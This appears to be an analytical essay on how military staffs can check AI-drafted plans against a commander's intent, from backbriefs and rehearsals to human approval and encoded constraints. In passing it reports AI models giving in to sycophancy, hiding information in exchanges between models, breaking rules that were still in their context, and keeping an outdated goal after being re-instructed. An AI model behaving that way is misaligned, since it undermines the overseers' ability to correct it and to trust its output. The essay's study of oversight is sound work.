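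Two models are especially likely to miss the same problem if they receive the same incomplete instructions. If the instructions omit the 18:00 deadline, both models could approve a plan that relieves the garrison at 19:00. A reviewing model may also withdraw its objections too easily. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the War College's oral examinations exposed sycophancy under pressure and answers that got worse as the conversation went on. A staff officer who insisted that a bad plan was fine might therefore get the model to agree.

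*Thumb on the scale* (2026), a paper on using wargame judging methods to improve AI judges, cites research on unfairness in language models' evaluations and a proposal to replace a single judge with a panel of different models. A panel could reduce the effect of any one model's quirks, but it wouldn't supply a deadline that nobody had mentioned. Mitchell and colleagues add that when one model plans and another evaluates, their exchanges can obscure important information before a person sees the result. Staff should therefore be able to read the reviewing model's objections, including those the planning model has marked as fixed.

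### Tired people make mistakes too

None of this shows that a staff without AI would produce better plans. The people in DASH-3 forgot parts of their briefing under pressure, and fewer than half of their options were viable. Breaking Defense observes of the trial that people do best at familiar tasks in familiar surroundings, conditions that may be absent in war. A program that checks march times is as accurate at 04:00 as at noon because it doesn't tire.

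People can also do great harm by rejecting a machine's correct output. In 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead.

Officers also reject sound plans from other people. *Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025) describes General Grant's 1863 plan to march deep into Confederate territory without supply lines and attack Vicksburg from the rear. General Sherman, an able commander, considered it reckless, but Grant captured the city. A reviewer who rejects everything unfamiliar would have stopped him, and might reject an equally good plan from a machine.

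A tool that checks the staff's own plan for problems avoids some of these difficulties. The officers have already thought about the problem, so the software's answer can't anchor them in the same way, and they have one plan to check instead of 300. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) mentions an American intelligence programme called REASON, which aims to evaluate and challenge analysts' conclusions. At the bridge, a similar tool might produce the question of how the second company will cross when the battalion has boats for only one. An officer can answer that in a minute by counting the boats, so a mistaken question wastes little time.

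A tool that questions plans could still talk a staff out of a good one, because language models can present wrong information confidently and invent justifications for it (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, *AI for Military Decision-Making*, 2025). It could also ask so many trivial questions that officers stop reading them. If it raised 50 points about each plan and each took two minutes to answer, answering them all would take an hour and 40 minutes, and the staff might skip an important one.

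## Which doctrine and training help people detect departures from intent?

Since long before planning software existed, armies have caught misread orders by having subordinates restate an order when they receive it, explain their own plans, rehearse together, report during the operation and discuss it afterwards. Staffs could apply similar checks to a planning tool, and a few groups of officers have tried something like this. No published study seems to have measured how many departures from intent any of these checks catches, whether a person or a program wrote the plan.

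### Confirmation briefs and backbriefs

In a confirmation brief, a subordinate restates the intent and tasks immediately after receiving an order. According to *Rehearsal Types, Techniques, and Considerations*, a chapter of a 1998 US Army newsletter, the subordinate covers the commander's intent, the unit's own task and purpose, and how its mission relates to those of other units. In the bridge example, the brigade commander would listen for the garrison and the 18:00 deadline. If a battalion commander mentions only "the bridge by 06:00", the brigade commander learns of the gap within a minute, before anyone has built a plan on it. The brief can also expose gaps in the senior commander's plan, according to *Confirmation Brief*, a Marine Corps University teaching page.

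A confirmation brief reveals little about the subordinate's plan, because the subordinate usually hasn't made one yet. It also can't reveal a misunderstanding when both people use the same words to mean different things. If the brigade commander thinks "bridge secure" means safe for tanks and the battalion commander thinks it means free of enemy soldiers, the battalion commander's restatement will still sound correct.

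In a backbrief, subordinates explain to their commander how they plan to carry out the mission. It comes later than a restatement, once they have a plan, so it can expose mistakes that a restatement does not reveal. For example, a battalion commander who repeated the rule about the hospital correctly might explain that the anti-tank missiles will go on a rise to the west. The brigade commander would then realise that the missiles will fire past the wards. The 1998 newsletter also advises commanders to use backbriefs to find problems in their own concept.

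*Types of Rehearsals*, from a 1991 Army newsletter, reports that 38 percent of task forces (battalions with other units attached) at the Army's combat training centres used backbriefs as their only rehearsal. The newsletter calls this unfortunate because backbriefs expose fewer problems than rehearsals in which people physically act out the plan. *Backbriefs*, an appendix to an older Army manual, gives the same warning about artillery support.

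The figure is 35 years old, and the newsletter doesn't give the number of task forces or report whether the 38 percent fought worse than the rest. It also uses "backbrief" for two events. In the first, subordinates repeat what the commander wants and why before they leave the orders meeting. In the second, they explain how they will carry out the order, ideally from a spot overlooking the ground. Some of the 38 percent may have done both, and others may only have restated the order.

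Backbriefs can also miss conflicts between units, because each subordinate describes only their own plan. Suppose the infantry battalion plans to evacuate its wounded along the only road to the bridge from 08:00, and the tank battalion plans to line up on that road at the same time. Both plans sound sensible on their own, so someone on the brigade staff will notice the conflict only if they remember the first when they hear the second.

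### Acting out the plan

A combined arms rehearsal checks whether subordinate units' plans fit together and will achieve the higher commander's intent. It normally takes place after those units have issued their own orders. Fawley (2025) explains in *Synchronizing Operations in Time, Space, Purpose* how the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment at Fort Irwin runs these rehearsals, which it does more than 24 times a year.

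The regiment's commander starts by describing the purpose, the key tasks, the end state, the main risks and how the fight will probably go. Everyone then fights the plan on a large map or a model of the terrain. For a defence, a turn goes like this:

1. An intelligence officer, playing the enemy commander, announces a move.
2. Whoever would see the move explains how they would spot and report it.
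3. The artillery officer and the aviation representatives describe what they would hit.
4. Engineers, air defenders and electronic warfare officers describe the obstacles, weapons and jamming the enemy would meet.
5. The ground commanders explain what their units would do.
6. The intelligence officer estimates both sides' losses, and the next turn starts from there.

In a rehearsal of an attack, the unit moves first and the enemy responds. A note taker announces each decision point as the unit reaches it. The commander asks questions such as "How long will it take?" and checks that the subordinates' plans fit the overall plan. Fawley wants people on their feet and moving around the map. One officer describes all the friendly starting positions so that the rehearsal doesn't turn into a long series of backbriefs.

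The brigade at the bridge could rehearse an enemy counterattack at 06:15. The artillery officer says the guns will fire on the road the enemy is using. An engineer points out that her soldiers will be inspecting the bridge by then, and someone measures the map and finds that the road passes 300 metres from the hospital. Each person's plan was reasonable on its own, and the problem appears only when they talk through the same ten minutes together.

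The result of a rehearsal depends on who attends. When the enemy is close, Fawley's regiment holds a smaller rehearsal that requires at least the commanders, the intelligence staff, the operations officer and the fire support officer. An engineer isn't on that list, so the rehearsal might reach the bridge without anyone mentioning the three hours the span needs. The commander and operations officer also choose which parts of the operation to rehearse, and they are unlikely to choose one that worries neither of them. The officer playing the enemy usually belongs to the staff that wrote the plan and may share its assumptions.

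Fawley considers the method very effective, and his regiment has had a lot of practice. But he doesn't compare the regiment with units that rehearsed differently, so this is an experienced officer's judgment rather than a test.

The 1998 newsletter notes that if the smallest units rehearse first, their leaders can show more accurately at the brigade rehearsal what they will do in the operation. Because commanders rarely have time to attend every subordinate rehearsal, the newsletter suggests that they go to the most important one and send the operations officer and the senior sergeant to the others, with authority to adjust the plan.

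### During and after the operation

Once the operation starts, subordinates report events and the staff looks for variances. According to the U.S. Army's 2026 paper on division planning, a division's assessment working group helps the commander and staff see how conditions are changing, and its daily update works like a small mission analysis. Reports can show that a good plan no longer serves its purpose, as with the cracked support. They are less useful when the person reporting has misunderstood the purpose, because a company that thinks its job is to kill the defenders will report success even if the bridge is on fire.

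In an after-action review, the participants discuss what they meant to do, what happened and why. A review can uncover a misreading that went unnoticed because of luck. For example, a company commander might admit that they hadn't known about the hospital and had spared it only because the missiles ran out. But if the missiles had not run out, the review would have come too late for the patients, and people who have just won may not look hard for mistakes. The 1998 newsletter also recommends a review after every rehearsal, when the unit still has time to correct the plan.

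### Shattuck's training method

Lawrence Shattuck turned his experiment on company commanders into a training exercise. Shattuck, in *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence*, describes it in these steps:

1. The commander and staff write an order based on one from higher headquarters, and brief it to the subordinate commanders.
2. The subordinates write their own orders and brief them back.
3. The executive officer, who is the unit's second in command, reads all the orders and writes three to five situation reports. In each, something has blocked the mission or it has succeeded unexpectedly, but the commander's intent can still guide a decision.
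4. The commander reads each report and reasons aloud on video about what each subordinate should do.
5. Each subordinate reasons aloud on video about the same reports.
6. The commander and each subordinate watch the recordings together, and the executive officer helps them find where their reasoning differs.

Shattuck tells the executive officer to consider more than whether the two actions match. The differences might involve doctrine, how each person handles uncertainty, too much reliance on the written order, or the balance between flexibility and coordination with other units.

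Suppose a report states that the defenders have fled and the battalion holds the bridge at 03:00. The brigade commander and the battalion commander both want the battalion to stay there, the first so that it can protect the engineers while they start early, and the second because the order doesn't mention going anywhere else. They would probably disagree if the next report showed enemy soldiers digging in at the ford. The brigade commander would expect a company to go and deal with them, but the battalion commander might still be waiting at the bridge.

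The method costs little because it needs only an order, a video camera, a recorder and a television, and a battalion can add it to an exercise it has already planned. It is also the most direct check on intent described here, because the subordinate can't rely on the plan.

Shattuck promises that, in a unit with a healthy command climate, this training "will dramatically improve" how people express and interpret intent, but he gives no evidence. In his experiment, he measured how often officers misread intent but didn't train them and test them again. The closest support comes from a study by Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani, in which subordinates agreed more with their leaders after discussing scenarios, although there was no control group. Shattuck also accepts that the exercise doesn't teach trust or personal knowledge of subordinates, which he thinks a commander has to build in other ways.

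### How to question a planning tool

A staff could adapt each of these checks for a planning tool:

| Check | What the staff asks the tool to do | Error it could expose at the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation brief | Restate the purpose, end state and limits before planning, and mark anything it inferred | The 18:00 deadline is missing |
| Backbrief | List its assumptions and explain how each task serves the purpose | It assumes boats for two companies |
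| Combined arms rehearsal | State what each unit does, minute by minute, as an officer plays the enemy | Artillery fires while engineers are on the span |
| Shattuck's surprises | Replan after the bridge falls, or after the battalion takes it early | It sends the tanks to the ford but leaves the engineers behind |
| Reports | Identify which assumptions a new report contradicts | It still plans for a 70-tonne span |
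| After-action review | Compare its plans with what the commander wanted, with each error logged by software version | It has forgotten the hospital in three exercises |

The restatement is the easiest of these to ask for and probably the least informative. The tool has already received the purpose as text, so a language model can paraphrase it without using it to choose a crossing time. In the experiments by Shen, Zhang and colleagues, the safety rule was still in the conversation when the models broke it. An officer can also repeat an order without understanding it, but a confused officer often hesitates or asks a question, while a model can write the same confident paragraph whether or not its plan follows from that purpose.

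A hypothetical example shows how a tool's replanning after a surprise can be better evidence that its plan follows the commander's intent than its restatement of that intent. Suppose 70 percent of the tool's plans follow the intent. The tool restates the intent well for 99 percent of those plans and 95 percent of the others. It replans sensibly after a surprise for 90 percent of the plans that follow the intent and 30 percent of those that don't. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a plan follows the intent is about 71 percent after a good restatement, or 0.7 × 0.99 ÷ (0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.95), and 87.5 percent after sensible replanning, or 0.7 × 0.9 ÷ (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3).

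| Result | Chance that the plan follows the intent |
|---|---|
| Before any check | 70% |
| Good restatement | 71% |
| Poor restatement | 32% |
| Sensible replanning | 88% |
| Poor replanning | 25% |

Asking the tool to restate the intent is worth a minute because a poor restatement is a serious warning, though a good one is only weak evidence that the tool has understood. Asking it to replan is a better test because it can't copy the answer from the order. For example, an officer might type "The span can now carry only 15 tonnes". If the tool moves the tanks to the ford and points out that the order must go out by 07:30, it has at least connected the weight limit with the garrison. Officers should write down their own answer before reading the tool's, so that it doesn't anchor them. They should also repeat the question, since a model may answer differently the next time.

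A tool's list of assumptions needs checking too. Officers can change one assumption and see whether the plan changes. For example, if the tool lists boats for one company as an assumption, changing that to boats for three companies should alter the plan.

In Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026), students and an instructor at the Army's Command and General Staff College describe a wargame in which an AI agent judged the result of each turn. The agent had doctrine manuals, the operation order and data on both forces. In one turn, a friendly battalion of three companies had to pin down more than five enemy companies. The agent estimated that the battalion would keep 75 percent of its combat power and the enemy would fall to 40 percent. The staff thought this was too optimistic and asked for the reasoning. The agent attributed the result to the aircraft, attack helicopters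 and artillery supporting the battalion.

The staff then ran the turn again with weaker support. The battalion kept 65 percent of its strength with weak artillery, 70 percent with weak air support, and 55 percent with both weak. The officers realised they had unknowingly assumed that the air and artillery support would have little effect.

The reruns show that the estimate depended on fire support and that the staff had a hidden assumption. They came from the same agent using the same tables, so they can't show that 75 percent was realistic or prove, as the article claims, that the agent's original logic was sound. The same problem affects the article's advice on prompts. The staff found that short prompts about the main effort gave more realistic results than detailed ones, but it judged realism partly by instinct, which in this turn had rested on an unchecked assumption.

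In another test at the college, a group without an intelligence officer used Anthropic's model Claude to work out which of five plans the enemy was following. Noll and McConnell (2026), in *Designing AI Integration*, report that the group told the model to cite its sources and to stop and ask when information was missing or contradictory. Over 40 simulated events, students who disagreed with the model made it defend its claims. They thought it gave too little weight to heavy bridging equipment on one of the enemy's routes, but they let it continue as a source of contrary opinion.

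Claude's final estimates were 60 to 65 percent for one enemy plan and 30 to 35 percent for the plan involving the bridging equipment. Noll and McConnell don't report which plan the enemy was following, so it isn't clear whether the students had caught an error or made one. Both tests also concerned the enemy and battle losses, not whether a plan served the commander's purpose.

### Rules for an AI-assisted staff

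Writing for the Modern War Institute, the three captains whose brigade used AI at Fort Polk recommend that before staffs adopt any tools, they name validators for each type of product and set up version control and a single authoritative copy of the plan. They believe a brigade that adopts AI without these controls is worse off than one that doesn't adopt it.

Each named validator is responsible for one kind of product. At the bridge, an engineer might check the crossing plan and a supply officer the fuel. This makes it harder to assume that someone else has checked a draft, and it puts people in charge of the facts they know best. But an order can miss the commander's purpose even if every annex is correct, so a staff should also name one officer to compare the finished order with the intent. In the peace-enforcement exercise, the group that understood the intent better had an officer in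 charge of something similar, though that may not be why it did better.

Version control matters more when software can rewrite an order in minutes. Suppose the commander moves the tanks' crossing from a bridge to a ford in version five of the plan, but the artillery officer is still working from version four. The guns will protect a bridge that the tanks are no longer using. A validator that reads either version alone will find no mistake.

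The captains also want units to write limits on AI into their standard procedures before an operation puts them under pressure. They say AI should not write the commander's intent, choose the decisive operation or produce anything that needs a commander's approval "without explicit human validation". Because of that last phrase, a staff could let a model draft the intent, have the commander approve it and still claim to have followed the rule. The captains themselves were stricter and kept AI out of the commander's intent altogether.

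The captains stressed tactical judgment and the commander's responsibility. Their brigade commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, gave reporters a different reason for not letting AI develop courses of action, which was that language models don't really understand three-dimensional space (Breaking Defense, *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning*, 2026). The difference matters when writing a rule, because only Bell's objection would disappear if a model learned to interpret terrain.

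Bell also describes how the brigade used the time it saved. In one defensive operation, the battalions had their orders 72 hours before the fight, which gave them time to build all the planned obstacles, rehearse, and then add more obstacles. This may be the best argument for letting software draft orders. Drafting is the part of planning that a validator can check most easily, and automating it frees hours that can go to backbriefs and rehearsals, although a tired headquarters could just as easily use them to produce more drafts.

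### Planning without the tool and making it fail

The captains recommend that staffs assume their connection will fail and rehearse planning without AI. This prepares them for jamming and preserves the skills they need to notice errors. In *What Must a Soldier Still Know?*, Reid (2026) asks commanders to draw a "competence line" by deciding which tasks to give to machines, which tasks to share with them, and which tasks soldiers must be able to do alone. Commanders would then train and assess people accordingly.

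Estimating how long a river crossing takes is probably a skill worth keeping in a brigade staff. An officer who can do it on paper in ten minutes can notice when the crossing time in a draft plan is off by an hour. Officers could make these estimates by hand every month and compare them with the tool's, to see whether their skills are fading and whether the tool is reliable.

Wilcox and Metcalf propose making models fail during officer training, before anyone uses them for real planning, so that officers see their limits. An instructor could delete a hospital from the input, give the tool two conflicting deadlines or change the number of boats halfway through the exercise. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fight*, published by the US Army War College, similarly proposes using wargames in officer education as a stress test.

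This exercise seems sensible, but officers would need to repeat it whenever the software changed. Seeing a tool fail badly might also teach them to reject everything it produces. Instructors should therefore mix sound plans with the broken ones and record how many of each the officers reject.

Officers may also be least able to spot errors where they most want help. Chapa and Cantu (2025), in *Human-Machine Planning*, describe four planning exercises in which some students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College could use a language model. Students used it more when they worked outside their own specialty. An Army artillery officer, for example, was much keener to use it when his role was logistics or information. An experienced logistician could probably catch a bad fuel estimate that the artillery officer would accept. This is another reason to use validators with the right expertise.

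Chapa and Cantu recommend requiring teams to use the model's output at set checkpoints, such as during mission analysis, when comparing courses of action and when assessing risk. They mainly wanted to get students to use the tool, because students tended to neglect it and talk to each other instead. If a team writes its own answer first, the same checkpoints could help it test both answers. The college's evidence, from surveys and the vendor's usage records, shows when students used the model but not whether they caught its mistakes.

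### Several framings at US Forces Japan

US Forces Japan used AI to produce several rival descriptions of the command's job, then looked for the point at which each stopped making sense. The original account is *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* (2026), by Christopher Denzel, a Marine Corps planner at the command. Denzel explains that the planners were writing a long-term campaign plan and used AI in their daily work rather than as an experiment. They worked mostly on classified networks with Claude Sonnet, through Maven, and also tried other models through a service called Ask Sage.

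The command has to keep forces ready, manage an alliance, carry out policy and conduct diplomacy, often at the same time. The models' framings were tidy and easy to defend, but each failed in some respect, usually because it treated one of the command's roles as secondary to another. New framings took little effort to produce, so the planners could make several and ask why each had failed. They concluded that no single framing would work and recommended that the commander accept three roles, each with its own missions and priorities.

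Denzel wants staffs to present AI-generated framings with an analysis of where each fails. He worries that a balanced, complete-looking plan can hide that nobody has decided what matters most. He has seen staffs treat coherent AI recommendations as an acceptable substitute for a decision.

The brigade at the river could use the same method and ask for three plans: one that assumes the division wants the garrison's soldiers back, one that assumes it wants the airfield, and one that puts the civilians in the town first. Where the plans conflict, the staff knows what to ask the division commander, who may not have realised that the written intent left the question open.

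This makes the method better at finding missing intent than at catching a plan that departs from clear intent. It also depends on the range of framings, because if every version assumes that the road bridge will survive, comparing them won't prompt anyone to question that assumption. Denzel's account covers one headquarters planning a long campaign, with no comparison group, so it can't show that a brigade with one night to plan would benefit. A brigade could still try the method with two framings and 20 minutes.

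### Doctrine and officer education in late 2026

American doctrine lags behind these practices. The Army's planning manual, FM 5-0, still has no chapter on AI-assisted staffs. The Fort Polk captains think it will eventually need one and don't want the Army to wait a decade to write it. In *The Evolution of the Loop*, published on an Army blog in October 2026, James Giordano and Elise Annett argued that command procedures need an overhaul because of AI.

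The Army's doctrine writers use a custom AI tool that gives them historical examples for their manuals (Stenson, 2026, *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force*). The tool could get new doctrine to units sooner, but it doesn't give staffs a way to check a plan.

Joint doctrine, which covers all the US services, can now change faster too. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSM 5120.01D* (2025), the manual for writing joint doctrine, introduced a category for emerging practices, a 300-day revision process and a 100-day process for changes. If a method such as named validators worked well in exercises, it could in principle enter joint doctrine within a year.

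Officer education has moved faster than doctrine, though the training can be brief. *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (Hauck, 2026) reports that students and faculty at the college received two hours of instruction before a one-day wargame in November 2025. The instruction covered using AI, writing prompts and overriding the output. In the wargame, 32 students completed nine turns with an AI agent built by students and instructors, compared with about two a day using dice. According to the Army's account, the agent revealed blind spots in the students' courses of action. The account doesn't include the number of errors students found in the agent's output, which would better indicate whether two hours was enough.

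Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026) describes how the college has also used a language model to play the higher headquarters in its final exercise. Students could practise confirmation briefs with such a model, and ask it what an order means, as often as they like. They would still need practice with a real commander, whose unstated preferences come from years of experience that the model doesn't have.

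Britain and NATO don't seem to have published any doctrine on how staffs should check AI-written plans. The public British work is mostly research, such as the evaluation by Turner, Leggatt and colleagues that used the invasion of Sicily. Individual authors in NATO countries have made proposals, but these don't bind NATO staffs. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, by an Italian Army officer, argues that doctrine and training must adapt. *Integration of AI into Tactical Planning Process*, an essay in a Lithuanian journal, argues that AI should support human judgment without replacing it.

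Hochfellner (*Operational Art In The Digital Age*, 2026) writes that training for planning large operations is not yet systematically designed to teach competence with AI. He proposes simulated planning exercises with compulsory pauses for reflection, partly to reduce automation bias. Those pauses would suit Shattuck's method. An instructor could block the plan, have the commander and the students each write down what they would do next, have the tool generate its own answer, and use the pause to work out why the answers differ.

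## Is a human's final approval enough?

A commander should approve any AI-written plan before it becomes an order, but that approval isn't enough by itself. By the time the commander sees the plan, the software may have chosen the route and timetable and discarded most of the alternatives. Some officers and researchers would therefore have people make certain decisions throughout planning. Others would build the commander's limits into the software beforehand, or treat the software like a subordinate who is free to act within the commander's intent. No published trial seems to have compared these approaches.

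### A person approves every plan

Final approval protects the intent only if the commander can understand the plan, has time to reject it and knows what the alternatives were. Staff officers don't always notice when a plausible plan is wrong, and a commander may not either.

The usual rule for strikes is that no machine may use lethal force without human approval. Annett and Giordano (2026), two researchers at the US National Defense University, argue in *Synthesized Command & Control*, an opinion essay for Breaking Defense, that this approval comes too late. By then, they say, algorithms may already have positioned the forces and prioritised the targets in ways that leave the human very little to choose from.

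The same thing can happen in planning. If a tool rules out the railway bridge and shows the brigade commander three versions of the attack on the road bridge, the commander can reject all three but has no obvious reason to. In that case, no human has made the most important decision, which was to drop the railway bridge.

Approving every intermediate choice would solve this, but Annett and Giordano accept that it would sacrifice the speed that makes AI attractive. If a brigade order involved 150 choices and the commander spent two minutes on each, the approvals would take five hours.

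The Army's seven-step planning process offers a compromise, because it already involves the commander at several points. A tool that turns a higher headquarters' order into a finished plan in one go skips those points, but the staff can restore them. For example, they could have the tool list every possible crossing and then wait for an officer, who would need only a few minutes to read the list and tell the tool to keep the railway bridge. This doesn't help if the tool leaves that bridge off the list.

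### Commanders keep certain decisions

Commanders can also reserve the decisions that depend most on their values and delegate the rest. The reserved decisions usually include the intent, the main effort (the unit or task that gets priority for support), how much risk to accept, and the use of force. The captains at Fort Polk made a similar division when they let software draft orders but not choose courses of action.

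In *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence*, Scherrenburg, a Dutch officer writing for NATO's Command and Control Centre of Excellence, thinks decisions with lethal or strategic consequences are more likely to need ethical consideration, while AI might validate non-lethal ones in a simulation. The commander would keep ultimate authority over both.

The approach assumes that people can separate the important decisions from the technical ones in advance. This is hard because a technical decision can settle an important one. The brigade commander might reserve the 07:00 choice between the bridge and the ford, and let the tool organise the fuel. To save on trucks, the tool sends all the fuel to the bridge. If the bridge then proves unusable, the commander can still order the tanks to the ford, but they have to wait three hours for fuel and reach the garrison at 20:30 instead of 17:30, well past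 the deadline. The fuel plan has left the commander with no workable alternative to the bridge, though nobody would have called it a lethal decision.

A human supply officer could make the same mistake, though one who had sat through the wargame would probably know why the ford mattered. A staff could require the tool to flag any delegated choice that closes or delays an option the commander has reserved. That would protect the ford, which is a reserved option, but not options nobody has thought of yet, such as the railway bridge.

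Even assembling a picture of the situation involves choices. Scherrenburg points out that filtering data can exclude vital information, and asks whether software should decide what to include. If a filter drops the report about the railway bridge because nobody asked for it, commanders will make every decision reserved for them without that report.

### Control built in beforehand

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute that human review is least reliable where the stakes are highest. He thinks it can work as a backstop in traffic management, for example, where people can see mistakes, revisit decisions and tolerate delays. In combat, people have little time and poor information, and often can't undo their actions, so a last-minute override is a weak safeguard against an algorithm's errors.

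His example is a white van. Intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers or a drone have just found one. It may carry explosives or a family. Santoro's argument goes roughly like this:

1. Any way of deciding, human or automated, has to trade the risk of missing a real threat against the risk of killing innocent people.
2. How to balance those risks is a question of policy and values, which looking harder at the van can't answer.
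3. The people who answer for the policy should settle it in advance, because individuals under stress will settle it inconsistently.
4. The most important human control is therefore over the design of the system.

A simple formula illustrates the second and third steps. Let *h* be the harm of attacking innocent people and *m* the harm of missing a threat. If those are the only two considerations, a soldier should fire only when the chance that the van is hostile is above *h* ÷ (*h* + *m*). A commander who thinks killing innocent people is nine times as bad as missing a threat would set the threshold at 9 ÷ 10, or 90 percent. A frightened soldier who weighs the two equally would set it at 50 percent. They could agree on the chance that the van is hostile and still disagree about whether to fire. The law of war is more complicated than this formula, but deciding whether to fire still requires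 weighing these harms, and Santoro would rather the weights came from doctrine than from whoever is on duty.

Santoro also answers the objection that every fight is too unusual for a model. He asks why a tired person with a few seconds should do better in a situation so new that a model with extensive data can't handle it. The person may do better by knowing something the model doesn't. Santoro's argument applies to operators who have no more information than the system. Someone watching a drone feed may be in that position, but a commander reading a plan often knows things that nobody wrote in the order, perhaps from speaking to the division commander that afternoon.

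In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) defends human judgment in ground combat by describing a time when his own was wrong. In August 2009, his Ranger platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

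Ramos thinks AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions in the reports, but he wants a person to make the lethal decision because software computes probabilities and doesn't understand what it sees. His story arguably supports Santoro's view more than his own, since an experienced leader with elite soldiers and air support still made the error. But it doesn't show that a machine would have done better. All three reports supported the same conclusion, and a program given only those reports might have reached it too.

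Santoro's case against late review is weaker for planning than for targeting. If a tool drafts an order at midnight for an attack at dawn, the staff has time to question and change it. He thinks human oversight can work under conditions close to these. His argument applies better when software rewrites a plan in the middle of a battle and the commander has two minutes to accept it.

He would keep people in operations, but operators would watch for signs that the whole system was failing, such as a drift in its pattern of engagements, instead of second-guessing each decision. This suits a system that makes hundreds of decisions a day, but a brigade that writes three orders in an exercise has too few to show a pattern.

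### Synthesized Command and Control

Annett and Giordano propose a more ambitious form of advance control, which they call Synthesized Command and Control, or SYNTHComm. People would encode the commander's intent and the rules of engagement as constraints, weights and rules about how much freedom the software has in different conditions. These would influence every decision the software made, and it would not pause for approval at a crucial point.

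The mathematics comes from signal processing, where engineers split a signal into slow and fast components. Annett and Giordano describe an AI agent's behaviour in the same way. The slow components are things that seldom change, such as intent, policy limits and long-term objectives. The fast ones are reactions to local events. *A(ƒ)* describes the agent's activity at each frequency, *W(ƒ)* is the weight that the commander's guidance gives to that frequency, and *S(ƒ)* is the behaviour that results. If the weights work as they do in an ordinary filter, then:

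S(ƒ) = W(ƒ) × A(ƒ)

A weight of 1 leaves a component unchanged, and a weight of 0.2 cuts it to a fifth. At the river, the purpose of relieving the garrison might have a weight of 1, while the agent's tendency to move companies after every new report might have a weight of 0.2. A single unconfirmed sighting at the ford would be unlikely to send a company marching there. If several scouts confirmed it, the weight could rise. Annett and Giordano's group is also working on representing control that people and machines share by degrees, using fuzzy logic, a branch of mathematics in which a statement can be partly true.

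For now the proposal is closer to an analogy than a working method. The essay reports no experiment and doesn't explain how to measure the frequency of "protect the hospital". It also uses *S(ƒ)* to mean the resulting behaviour in the text and the supervisory constraints in the diagram's caption. The proposal's constraints would be better suited to protecting the hospital than its weights, which wouldn't reliably protect it on their own.

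A bigger problem is implicit intent, which the commander leaves unsaid. The brigade commander might encode the 18:00 deadline, the 70-tonne requirement and the artillery ban. The software must then choose where to park the ammunition trucks. It picks the hospital car park, which has a hard surface, is close to the road and meets every constraint. A person looking at the map would probably object, but under SYNTHComm nobody has to look at it before the trucks move.

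Changed circumstances are also difficult. At 07:10, the garrison breaks out of the town and leaves the airfield undefended, and the division wants the brigade to secure the airfield instead. The intent has changed within a minute, but SYNTHComm classes intent as a slow component and preserves it for continuity. Its designers could add a rule for a change of mission, and the proposal mentions conditions for moving between modes of control. Somebody still has to foresee the change or enter it, and a language model may keep following its old goal even after someone edits its instructions.

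According to the diagram's caption, influence shifts from human supervision to the machine as conditions become more dynamic. This shift makes sense if the machine only has to react faster, such as by moving a company out of artillery fire. But it is risky if the purpose has changed, because the machine gains freedom when the intent it is following may be out of date.

Encoding limits is still worthwhile because software can apply them to every draft at any hour. But it is dangerous to treat the encoded limits as the commander's whole intent. A brigade could use them and also have an officer who knows the commander's purpose check the plan against the map.

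### Machines as subordinates

Mission command might seem to solve the problem already. A battalion commander gives a company commander a purpose and limits but doesn't approve every decision, so perhaps a machine could also choose its own method within the purpose and limits it is given.

The American strategist John Boyd described the German version of mission command as a contract in which the subordinate agrees to serve the superior's intent and the superior agrees to give the subordinate wide freedom in how to carry it out. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, an article that quotes Boyd, supports using AI under mission command but wants people to keep authority over the options that machines generate. Its authors ask for ways to intervene, criteria for aborting an action, and a clear division between human and machine authority. They don't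 think people are inherently better than machines at following intent, and they describe misalignment as first a problem between humans.

Software can't really be a party to Boyd's contract, because it hasn't agreed to anything and no one can hold it to an agreement. But if the commander only needs to predict what a subordinate will do, a tool that had responded well to a hundred surprises of the kind Shattuck gave to company commanders might justify some freedom, at least until the next software update. Even then, a good record with river crossings would be weak evidence of how the tool would behave in a city, and the tool might not detect when a situation was beyond its abilities and it should ask.

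In *Humanity's Last Order*, Lacey (2026) predicts that AI will entirely control at least the decisive early battles of future wars, and that any military that keeps humans "in the loop", or even supervising, will lose. His argument depends on the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every cognitive task at least as well as people. He expects this by 2035 even on a cautious reading of the AI companies' forecasts. He concludes that officers will need to understand war more deeply than before.

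Speed matters less when planning isn't the slowest part of the operation. If software plans the crossing in a minute and an officer reviews it for 30, the tanks still can't reach the garrison until ten hours after the battalion takes the bridge. Skipping the review would shorten the operation by about 5 percent. Lacey's argument is much stronger for a fight between drone swarms, where 30 minutes could be the entire battle, though even there a faster decision helps only if it serves the right purpose.

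### Which rules apply to a planning tool?

The main American rule on autonomous weapons does not cover software that only plans. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. But the directive excludes autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems".

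A tool that drafts an order for a person to approve therefore falls outside the directive, even if the order leads to an attack. If the plan includes an autonomous weapon, the directive covers the weapon and the people who use it, but not the software that suggested using it. A planning tool connected to weapons so that it could choose and attack targets by itself would meet the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, so the directive could then apply to it.

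Santoro notes that even for weapons, the directive doesn't require a person to approve each use of force. Annett and Giordano complain that it doesn't explain how human involvement should work in practice. But one of its rules would be useful for planning software. A weapon must be able to complete an engagement within limits of time and area that fit the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator. A planning tool could likewise stop and ask when it can't meet the 18:00 deadline without endangering the hospital.

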